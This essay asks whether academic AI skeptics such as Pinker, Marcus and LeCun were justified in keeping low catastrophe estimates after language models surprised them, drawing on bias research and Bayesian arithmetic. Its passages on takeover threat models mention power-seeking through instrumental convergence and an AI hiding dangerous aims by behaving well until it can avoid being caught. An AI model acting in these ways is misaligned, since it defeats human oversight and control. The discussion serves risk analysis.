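# Academic AI Skeptics Who Kept Low Catastrophe Estimates While Their Reasons Changed

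## Who the skeptics are and what a low estimate rests on

Some researchers who study minds and machines have long thought artificial intelligence very unlikely to destroy humanity. Several of them doubted that machines would come near human ability any time soon, and treated that doubt as one reason not to worry. Then language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, did much that some of these researchers had not expected. Most of them still call a catastrophe very unlikely, though not always for the reasons they stressed before. What should an observer conclude when someone's reason for thinking something unlikely fails, but the person still thinks it unlikely?

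Whether a skeptic can reasonably keep a low estimate after one reason for it fails depends on what else supported the estimate. Suppose an engineer says a dam will hold because the winter was dry, then says after a wet winter that it will hold because the spillway is sound. The engineer may be right both times, but it matters whether the first report mentioned the spillway. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence best supports. Updating is changing a probability by as much as new evidence warrants, which may be very little if the evidence affects only one of several reasons. An offsetting revision lowers one factor in an estimate by enough to cancel a rise in another. It is legitimate if the person has learned something about the lowered factor, and suspicious if the only change is that the old reason failed.

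Five people are central to this report. Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who writes on language, reason and the decline of violence. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks alone will not produce general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. The report includes Yann LeCun for comparison because his low estimate comes from within machine learning. He helped invent modern neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs.

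The skeptics differ in both their level of concern and their reasoning. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus is much more worried about AI in general. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but two months later he declined to sign a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Between those two decisions, he called for a national or international AI agency at a US Senate hearing, as Terra Daily reported. Marcus also expects superhuman machines eventually, whereas Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated upward. Because their reasons differ, a fault in one person's reasoning is not evidence against the others.

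The surprise came over about four years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, building each with broadly the same method but far more computation. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs, while GPT-4 could write working computer code and pass professional exams, although nobody had programmed rules of grammar or logic into it. GPT-4 also solved problems that Marcus had shown earlier models failing, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recounts this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which also quotes Pinker's doubts at several stages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in an email exchange on the subject in 2022, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker, Marcus and two others were on the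 whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Alexander is Pinker's opponent in this dispute, and Aaronson is in part, but Pinker himself has conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* (2026). LeCun has conceded much less. He was still calling the models "very limited" at a lecture in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

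### What an estimate has to specify

A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number means little unless its author names the outcome and the horizon, the period the estimate covers. Public debate often omits both. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) set two well-known estimates side by side. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is larger, but it has no date and may well cover outcomes that leave most people alive.

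Even within one group, estimates can vary widely with the wording of the question. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by the end of the century and a 2.1% chance that it kills at least a tenth of the population, as The Irish Times reported in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The deadline matters as much. In a September 2026 column for the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford described a project in which AI systems estimated the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

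Most of the skeptics avoid giving figures. Pinker calls most of his opponents' scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but a person could reject every scenario proposed so far and still allow some chance of one that nobody has thought of. Marcus gives a date in the title of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), but a confident view about 2030 does not cover the rest of the century. "Very unlikely" is also vague enough that someone could move from one in a million to one in fifty and still use the phrase. So when a skeptic appears to have kept an estimate, an observer can often confirm only that the wording has stayed the same.

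In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that asking for numbers would not help policymakers much. They see only three ways to convince a doubter that a probability is right. A forecaster can argue from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. A forecaster can also calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, and those judgments vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

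Track records do not settle who is right, because forecasters who are good at predicting ordinary events may still be badly wrong about rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every risk smaller than that. To show with confidence that the first forecaster is better, an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in October 2026, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous and still did not come from "a validated model or method".

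Their argument is about policy. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want governments to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it doesn't excuse a scholar from defending a low estimate, since the method behind "very unlikely" is no better than the method behind 10%.

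Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of a skeptic's reasoning can still be checked. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, which can prove right or wrong within a few years, and they want forecasters to explain the evidence behind a number. An observer can therefore compare what a skeptic expected machines to do with what machines did, and can compare the reasons the skeptic gave at different dates. They can also test whether the skeptic's beliefs are consistent. Someone who comes to think powerful AI is more likely this century, and changes no other belief, must also think catastrophe this century is somewhat more likely, whatever their starting figure. But nobody can show that a skeptic who said 0.1% was wrong because the right answer was 1%.

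*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws its skeptical arguments from popular media and finds that academic writing gives them much less attention. Columns, posts and interviews rarely specify carefully which outcome they mean or over what period, and a writer may choose a reason because it suits the day's news. A new reason in these sources is therefore weaker evidence of a changed belief than it would be in a series of technical papers.

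### Four places where the path could be blocked

Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. For a machine of either kind to destroy humanity by its own action, someone would have to build it, and it would have to escape human control, have some reason to act against people, and succeed. A skeptic can deny any one of these steps, and each denial is a separate premise for a low estimate.

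Marcus states all four in one sentence of the 2026 essay. He does not believe machines are trying to take over the world or will be soon. They are not superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be. People could unplug them. Even if all that went wrong, he adds, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to every human dying.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), gives a more systematic list. It starts from a two-step argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect one of those steps to fail, and the paper describes four main ways this could happen. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. Under "alignment",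 powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying people. Under "oversight", some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The skeptics' premises fit these four categories only roughly.

| Premise | Claim | Nearest survival story |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Human-level AI is far off, so there is little danger now and much time to prepare | Technical plateau, but a temporary one |
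| Control | People will build, test and supervise AI so that it stays under control | Oversight, and partly alignment |
| No-drive | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate, so AI will not seek power | Alignment |
| Resilience | Even a hostile and capable AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity | None of the four |

The timeline row shows a poor fit because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and a delay of fifty years offers no protection over such a period. By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices. They think the claim that larger language models will never reach human level may bear on the next few decades more than on millennia. The timeline premise could be almost enough on its own to support a low estimate that covers only the next ten years. LeCun denies that language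 models lead to human-like intelligence, but he is developing a different architecture that he hopes will lead there, as Alliancy describes, so he needs another reason for a low estimate over a long horizon.

Cappelen and colleagues observe that the no-drive premise doesn't require AI to be kind. For humanity to survive, it is enough that AI has no goal that involves destroying people, even as a means. The dispute is over whether AI would have reason to destroy people as a means to other goals. Instrumental convergence is the argument that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost anything. If the argument is sound, a machine could seek power without any inborn taste for domination. The strength of the argument is unsettled, and in a later reply to critics Cappelen and colleagues grant that an AI might want power to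 some degree without wanting it enough to wipe people out. The premise also doesn't address misuse, such as a terrorist group using a powerful and obedient machine for its own ends.

The scheme has no proper place for resilience. The closest it comes is a marginal case that Cappelen and colleagues call "incredible good luck", in which powerful systems repeatedly try to destroy humanity and always fail. Cappelen and colleagues expect such luck to run out. A defender of the resilience premise would answer that the systems would fail mainly because killing everyone is physically hard. In *كيف تفكر في نهاية العالم؟* ("How to think about the end of the world"), the Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes reports that killer robots have limited batteries and can carry only so much ammunition, and that existing nuclear arsenals appear too small to cause a winter that kills everybody. These obstacles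 make extinction harder, but they are much less reassuring about a disaster that kills billions, so the premise gives weaker support to a low estimate that also covers disasters short of extinction.

In response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their four stories may not cover every way of surviving. They are willing to add a fifth, in which well-behaved AI systems keep dangerous ones in check. They agree that their method therefore gives an upper limit on the risk but doubt that it overstates the risk by much, whereas a skeptic who relies on resilience will think it does.

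The four stories work as successive layers of protection, and humanity is lost only if all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by judging how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones already have, then multiplying those chances. This condition matters for skeptics who give up the timeline premise, which appealed partly because it would give people decades to learn how to supervise powerful machines. Skeptics who fall back on control now face the harder question of how well people would manage it with less time.

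## The case that the reasons were replaced to save the conclusion

A harsher view is that these skeptics started with the low estimate and chose the timeline premise because it was the handiest argument for it. When language models weakened that argument, the skeptics took up another. On this view, they would keep the estimate and find yet another argument even if someone showed that people could not supervise a superintelligence.

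### The logic of the charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, set out the reasoning long before language models worked well. His essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs, such as a blue stamp, make it more or less likely that a box holds the diamond. The owner of box B outbids the other owner for a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favor and leaves out the rest. A curious person lists all the signs first and only then writes down a probability, say 85%. The two pages may look much alike, but different signs would have changed the curious person's number and not the arguer's conclusion, which is evidence only of which owner paid more.

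Usually nobody can find out what a person would have concluded from different evidence. The skeptics are an exception because the evidence on one of their premises changed within a few years, while they were writing about it in public.

In a second essay, *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no PhD. He predicts that if he earned one, they would tell him to come back when he was famous and had tenure. His example is Eric Drexler, who met similar demands when he proposed molecular nanotechnology. Drexler spent six years working out the technical details and got a doctorate for it, but as far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had asked for credentials did not change their minds. Yudkowsky uses "true" reason to mean whatever originally caused the rejection, which may not be the best reason available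 or the one the person gives when asked.

The combined charge from these essays is that if a skeptic's low estimate depended on human-level AI being far off, it should have risen when AI advanced faster than the skeptic expected. If it did not rise, that premise was probably not what kept it low.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skeptic who really relied on the timeline premise would have a 20% chance of still calling catastrophe very unlikely after the surprise of GPT-4, and that a skeptic who relied on something else would have a 90% chance. An observer who started with even odds between the two, and then saw the skeptic keep the estimate, should be about 82% confident that something else was supporting it. That could be a wish, or it could be a good argument that the skeptic had seldom made. If both would preserve the estimate equally well, the fact that the skeptic kept it isn't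 evidence for one over the other.

To show that a skeptic is rationalizing, a critic needs to know whether the skeptic mentioned the new reason before the surprise or has since learned anything that supports it. It also matters whether the new reason is harder to test than the old one. The claim that a certain kind of program will never write working code can be refuted within a year, but the claim that superintelligent machines will have no interest in power can't be decisively refuted until somebody builds one.

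The bias may also be only partial. One reader of *The Bottom Line* imagined an author who pencils in an answer of 65 when an unbiased look at the evidence would give 45. The author then works through the arguments and ends up at 55, which is closer but still wrong. A skeptic could likewise adjust to the evidence in the right direction, but too little, and still call catastrophe "very unlikely".

Yudkowsky attached warnings to both essays. He meant the diamond story as advice for checking one's own thinking, because anyone can dismiss any opponent as a clever arguer. Even a clever arguer who says it is daytime because the sun is shining is probably right. He also thought that psychoanalyzing an opponent in public tends to ruin the conversation.

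### Who has made it

The general charge has no single well-known author. Scott Alexander makes a version of it, but only against Pinker. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made an earlier and broader accusation in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He accused prominent AI researchers of "various forms of denial". He was most suspicious of a report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, which stated that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found this an astonishing reversal for a field that had pursued human-level AI all along, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Because the report gave no argument for the claim, he suspected tribalism, an urge to defend AI against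 what looked like attacks on it.

Russell wrote in the year GPT-2 was released, about people who denied that superhuman AI would come, so his accusation does not cover people who later conceded that progress had surprised them but kept a low estimate of catastrophic risk. When he turns to Pinker, Brooks and LeCun, he mostly argues against their reasons rather than questioning their motives.

His quotations also contradict the crudest version of the charge, that Pinker and LeCun invented the control and no-drive premises after language models surprised people. By 2019 Pinker had already appealed to the safety culture of advanced societies and objected that people project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and LeCun had said that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. Both premises were therefore in print before GPT-3. A critic can still make the narrower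 and much more plausible charge that the two men once relied on long timelines as well as these premises and now rely almost entirely on the premises, without any new evidence that they are sufficient.

### What the laboratory studies found

Psychologists have studied how people treat unwelcome evidence since at least the 1970s. In the best-known experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. Guess and Coppock (2020) report that supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents preferred the other study by 1.8. By the end, the mixed evidence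 seemed to have driven the two groups further apart, with supporters saying they had become more favorable to the death penalty and opponents saying they had become less favorable.

When the students had seen only a study's result, however, both groups reported moving toward it. Supporters who read that the death penalty does not deter murder said they had moved 0.7 points against the death penalty. After they had read the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favor. They resisted the finding only once they had something to argue with. An academic surprised by a language model always has something to argue with, because every model makes foolish mistakes that somebody will post online.

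The biased ratings of evidence have replicated well, but the polarization has not. The political scientists Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure on 118 people online in 2014, and again each side thought the study that supported its view was better conducted, by 3.24 points among supporters and 2.81 among opponents. Lord and his colleagues had measured polarization by asking students how much they thought their views had changed. Later researchers measured opinions before and after, and none of their replications found the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also gave everyone the same mixture of evidence, so it had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of what they had read. They found no backlash in any of the three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal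 Information Cause Backlash?*, and the later *Errata* corrected some participant counts without changing that conclusion.

The experiments support the claim that people inspect unwelcome evidence more harshly, but they don't show that people normally refuse to change their minds at all. If a skeptic's stated estimate never changed, ordinary bias is not enough to explain it. Either the skeptic had other reasons, the bias was unusually strong, or the skeptic privately changed the estimate.

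*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias who now works on AI alignment, puts the usual gap between people's ratings of evidence they like and evidence they dislike at roughly 8% to 16%. The gap can be much larger among people with strong opinions, a lot of knowledge and time to think, a description that fits both academic skeptics and their opponents. In a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, it reached 30% to 40% in such a group, whose members spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disliked, mostly finding fault with them. According to the essay, knowledge and intelligence do not usually reduce the bias, although some well-publicized findings that they make it worse failed to replicate.

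Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested more directly what happens to a belief when the reasons for it fail. They gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some participants to explain in writing why this would be so. They then told participants that the case studies were fictitious. Many went on believing in the relationship they had read about, and writing an explanation made the belief more persistent. This is plausibly because people remember their explanation, and it still sounds right to them, after the evidence for it has been discredited.

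Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, had already found this effect in 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates, who still partly believed they were good or bad at a task after learning that their scores had been random. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance* found it again in a later firefighter experiment, where the arguments that came most readily to participants' minds followed the same pattern as their beliefs. Crawford (2021), in a preregistered replication on political opinions, confirmed the related finding that people who give reasons for a view come to hold it more strongly. A scholar who has spent years explaining in books and columns why machines are no threat has practiced giving reasons far more than any laboratory participant.

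The comparison has a limit, though. The firefighter participants learned that their only evidence was worthless, so whatever remained of their belief was plainly an error. Language models undermined one of the skeptics' premises but left the others about as strong as before.

### What people can talk themselves into

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of many earlier experiments by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, gave the standard account of how wishes influence reasoning. She held that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and keep the conclusion only if they succeed. In her account, the wish influences which memories they search for and which rules of evidence they apply. In one of Kunda's experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article that linked caffeine to a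 disease in women. Men, who had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference.

Kunda's paper is a review, so no single experiment could replicate it, but newer studies support its main idea. Some also address an old objection, that people who seem to be reasoning from a wish may only be starting from different beliefs. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a 2024 experiment that measured prior beliefs separately and found that preferences still affected how people judged a study's methods. Another experiment, from 2002, used a logic puzzle that most people fail because they don't look for the case that would disprove the rule. About 15% normally looked for it, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die early. The essay concludes that motivation probably causes a good part of the bias in these experiments, but notes that the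 direct evidence is limited.

Kunda's account makes the charge against the skeptics more believable because it predicts that an intelligent person who wants to keep a conclusion will drop an argument that would no longer persuade a neutral observer and move to a premise that is still respectable. Such a person would concede that language models can write code once everyone can see that they do. An honest reasoner who had several good arguments and lost one would do the same, however, so Kunda's theory fits the skeptics' behavior without showing that a wish to keep the conclusion caused it.

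### How experts explain away failed forecasts

Undergraduates reading about firefighters are in a very different position from professors defending a published view. The experts psychologist Philip Tetlock studied in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) are a closer comparison. Over about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs for a living. In one part of the study, he asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of a situation was correct, and how likely if a rival's was. Their answers determined how far they should shift toward the rival's view if events went against their own. When that happened, they generally shifted much less than they should have. Experts who explained the world through one big idea were the most reluctant to shift. Many experts also misremembered their original forecasts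 as closer to what had happened, which is a good reason to judge the AI skeptics by what they wrote at the time.

Tetlock catalogued the defenses that experts used after a failed forecast. Each has a counterpart that a skeptic could use after underestimating language models.

| Defense | What the expert says | A form an AI skeptic's reply could take |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions did not hold | The forecast assumed something that never happened | The prediction was about neural networks alone, and the new systems add search and other tools |
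| Outside shock | Something unforeseeable intervened | Nobody could have known that companies would spend so much on computing power |
| It almost happened | The forecast came very close to being right | Progress was about to stall when someone found a new training method |
| Only the timing was off | The event is still coming | The approach will hit its limits, just later than expected |
| The subject is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast such things | Technology always surprises people, so one miss means little |
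| The right mistake | It was better to err in that direction | Doubting the hype did less harm than spreading panic would have done |
| Bad luck | Improbable things sometimes happen | The skeptic called the advance unlikely, never impossible |

Any of these replies may be true. Companies did spend extraordinary sums, and some newer systems do combine neural networks with other methods. Tetlock accepted that such defenses could be sound in a particular case, but he was suspicious because experts used them unevenly. Those whose forecasts had failed were quick to say that they had nearly been right, while those whose forecasts had succeeded seldom said that they had nearly been wrong. A fair test of a skeptic is whether he also discounts his successes. If he dismisses a missed prediction about GPT-4 because technology is unpredictable, he should also give himself little credit for correctly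 predicting that some product would disappoint.

Tetlock's list of seven defenses fits the skeptics only in part. All seven protect a forecast that has failed. The skeptics' expectations about what machines could do failed, but no event has refuted their low catastrophe estimates. The charge against them is mainly that they stopped relying on long timelines and began to rely on human control or on machines' lack of ambition, and that move isn't on Tetlock's list. A skeptic who makes it has given up the old forecast and kept the conclusion for a different reason, and Tetlock's results give little basis for judging whether that is a fault.

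### Motives on both sides

A charge of motivated reasoning needs a motive, and the most obvious one is reputation. Yudkowsky lists the fear that someone could disprove a past mistake among the hidden sources of disagreement, and well-known academics have made many checkable statements. But skeptics who admit they underestimated language models, as Pinker has, have already accepted much of the damage to their reputations.

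A critic might also say that some skeptics are protecting a theory of the mind. If a psychologist has argued that human thought needs special machinery, a program that writes well without it counts against that argument. This could explain why someone would belittle what the models do. But it explains a low catastrophe estimate poorly, because a theory of how people learn language has almost no bearing on whether a powerful machine would be dangerous.

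Distaste for the people who warn of catastrophe fits the charge better. Yudkowsky suspects that many people immediately reject talk of superintelligence because it reminds them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and look for reasons afterwards. That reaction would persist however much language models improved, as the charge requires. But it need not be mere prejudice, since past predictions of the end of the world were wrong.

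Russell's suspicion of tribalism fits people who build AI, such as LeCun, far better than it fits Marcus, who has spent years criticizing the industry. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University, describe different pressures on academics. AI threatens their livelihoods and their status as experts, and in their circles opposing it has become a mark of moral seriousness. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But they mainly criticize arguments about unreliability, water use and copyright, and the pressures they describe seem more likely to raise a catastrophe estimate than to keep it low. A professor who resents AI and wants to condemn it has good reason to call it dangerous. The pressures would favor a low estimate only in someone who regards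 talk of extinction as advertising for the industry.

People who warn of AI catastrophe have similar motives. They too have reputations and friends who share their views, and some have built careers on the danger. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* mentions loyalty to a theory or a group, and the satisfaction of seeing oneself as farsighted or as brave enough to "look doom in the face". Scientists in other fields suspect each other of similar bias. Schweinsberg (2015), writing about disputes over failed replications in psychology, mentions both motivated reasoning by the original researchers and complaints that the replicators were skeptical from the start.

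People who warn of AI catastrophe have also been accused of replacing their reasons. In late 2024, news reports suggested that larger language models were bringing smaller gains. *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, a polemic from that time, accused "AI Doomers" of calling this obvious and moving the goalposts, when their case for restricting AI had assumed that no such limit existed. The models went on improving quickly, so the polemic was wrong about the technology. But it inferred bad faith from a failed premise and an unchanged conclusion, as the skeptics' critics do. Anyone who thinks that inference is too quick here should also be wary of it when critics apply it to the skeptics.

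## The case that keeping the estimate was sound

A defender of the skeptics can answer that the low estimate rested on several reasons and that language models removed only one of them. The defender can also argue that the new systems provided evidence about the other reasons and strengthened some of them. Or the defender can say that the estimate did rise, by the right amount, from a very low starting point. One skeptic could give all three answers, but they imply different estimates.

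### The estimate as a product

For AI to cause a catastrophe by its own action, human-level AI has to arrive within the horizon (A), it has to act against human control (B), and people have to fail to stop it (C). The estimate is then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is the chance that AI acts against human control if human-level AI exists. P(C given A and B) is the chance that people then fail to stop it. Below, the letters alone also stand for these probabilities. The timeline premise keeps A low, the no-drive premise lowers B, the resilience premise lowers C, and the control premise lowers both B and C somewhat.

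The formula doesn't assume that the three events are independent, because its conditional probabilities account for any dependence between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula, but adds a separate term for routes that bypass the main path, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power with no single disaster. It warns against dropping that term unless one is willing to call its probability zero. The formula here leaves out both those routes and misuse, which would need its own term, so the product is a lower limit on the total risk.

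Other writers divide the path differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts with the arrival of transformative AI and an AI takeover, then adds up two separate paths from there to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses six stages and a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a 65% chance that people could build AI systems able to plan, understand power and beat the best humans at skills such as research or hacking. He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive. He then gave a 65% chance that dangerous systems would do over a trillion dollars of damage, a 40% chance that this damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly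 everyone, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%.

Suppose a skeptic in 2019 puts A, B and C at 0.1 each for this century, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Then language models improve much faster than the skeptic expected, and A rises to 0.8. That figure is no longer unusual, since most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. If B and C stay the same, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

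Estimates of 0.1% and 0.8% both count as low, but the second is eight times the first. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive rises from 8 million to 64 million.

The example also partly supports the first defense. With B and C each at 0.1, the estimate can't go above 1% even if human-level AI is certain. A critic who expects a skeptic to become alarmed after giving up the timeline premise is assuming that B and C are large, which is usually what the two disagree about.

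How much the estimate should rise depends on how low A was initially. The table uses invented figures and keeps B and C at 0.1.

| A before the surprise | A afterwards | Estimate before | Estimate afterwards | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.06 times |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 times |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 800 times |

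Someone like Marcus, who presumes that superhuman machines will come eventually, may belong in the top row if the estimate covers a long enough period. In that case, GPT-4 gave him almost no reason to change his long-run estimate, though it could have changed his estimate for the next decade substantially. Someone who had thought human-level AI nearly impossible this century belongs in the bottom row.

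Some people who give low estimates of catastrophe still expect AI to do serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters' median estimate was 70% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, but under 1% that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then. Their low estimate must therefore rest on something they expect to stop a disaster from growing.

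### When the estimate rises and is still low

Marcus has openly used the third defense. In May 2025 he thought extinction by AI was vanishingly unlikely. Two months later, he put it at "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He raised his estimate because he worried that a reckless and very powerful person could spread badly controlled AI and robots around the world. He was no more impressed by the technology than before, and still considered Elon Musk's chatbot Grok a long way from AGI. He also still thought some people would survive, because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread over the whole planet. So his estimate did respond to events, though they concerned human recklessness and didn't change his timeline.

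A rise of this kind can be rational, but the skeptic should not have expected it. Carlsmith's later essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why. A consistent person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So nobody should think there is more than a 1 in 2 chance that their probability will double, or more than a 1 in 10 chance that it will grow tenfold. The invented skeptic at 0.1% should have seen at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever reaching 0.8%. If the same skeptic now says that anyone could have foreseen language models improving, then 0.1% was already too low in 2019.

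The constraint is severe for very small estimates. Carlsmith takes the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which Thorstad has since called too generous. Someone with that estimate must put the chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it above 0.2% at no more than 1 in 10,000. A skeptic could have been that sure no such evidence would appear, but few people are that sure of anything about technology.

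Carlsmith also thinks that people who consider catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to grow less worried as evidence comes in, and that repeated rises in their estimates are a warning sign. He allows an exception that fits the skeptics well. If someone sees a small risk that depends on a likely event, their estimate will rise as the event approaches and fall only when the danger fails to appear. In the invented example, the estimate would rise toward 1% as human-level AI got closer, then drop once such systems existed and had caused no catastrophe. Several rises in a row would not prove a mistake, provided the estimate stayed below that limit.

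Carlsmith tested his 5% estimate by asking what it implied about that later moment. If the advanced systems in his first stage were certain to be feasible, his other numbers gave a risk of about 8%. He was therefore predicting that, when faced with machines better than people at science and strategy, he would feel 92% sure that there would be no catastrophe. He didn't believe he would feel that way, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The invented skeptic would have to be 99% sure. Carlsmith grants that future fear can be a poor guide, since someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't think a crash is more likely just because they know they will panic on the plane. But he trusts his future self on this subject because he will have seen more by then.

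### What it takes to cancel the rise

A skeptic who says the estimate has not moved at all has to lower another factor to offset the rise in A. With A at 0.8 and C still at 0.1, the estimate returns to 0.1% only if B falls to 0.001 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0125. The skeptic would have to lower the chance that human-level AI would act against human control from 1 in 10 to 1 in 80.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence this would take. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

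- Odds on B before: 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 9
- Odds on B afterwards: 0.0125 ÷ 0.9875, or 1 to 79
- Strength of evidence needed: 79 ÷ 9 ≈ 8.8

The skeptic must have seen evidence about 8.8 times more likely if human-level AI would stay under control than if it would not. Passing a test that controllable systems pass 88% of the time and uncontrollable ones 10% of the time would be such evidence. If the skeptic has also learned something about C, the reduction can be split between B and C. Lowering each to about 0.035 gives the same total and requires, for each, evidence about three times more likely if the reassuring answer is true than if it is false.

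The polite behavior of today's chatbots is probably weaker evidence than this. Carlsmith points out that a system with dangerous long-term aims might behave well for years, because open defiance would get it caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we would see such good behavior 95% of the time if future AI is going to be controllable and 60% of the time if it isn't. The behavior is then only about 1.6 times as likely if future AI is going to be controllable, so B falls from 0.1 to about 0.066 and the estimate comes to roughly 0.5%. Getting back to 0.1% would take five independent observations of that strength, and chatbots trained by similar methods don't provide independent observations.

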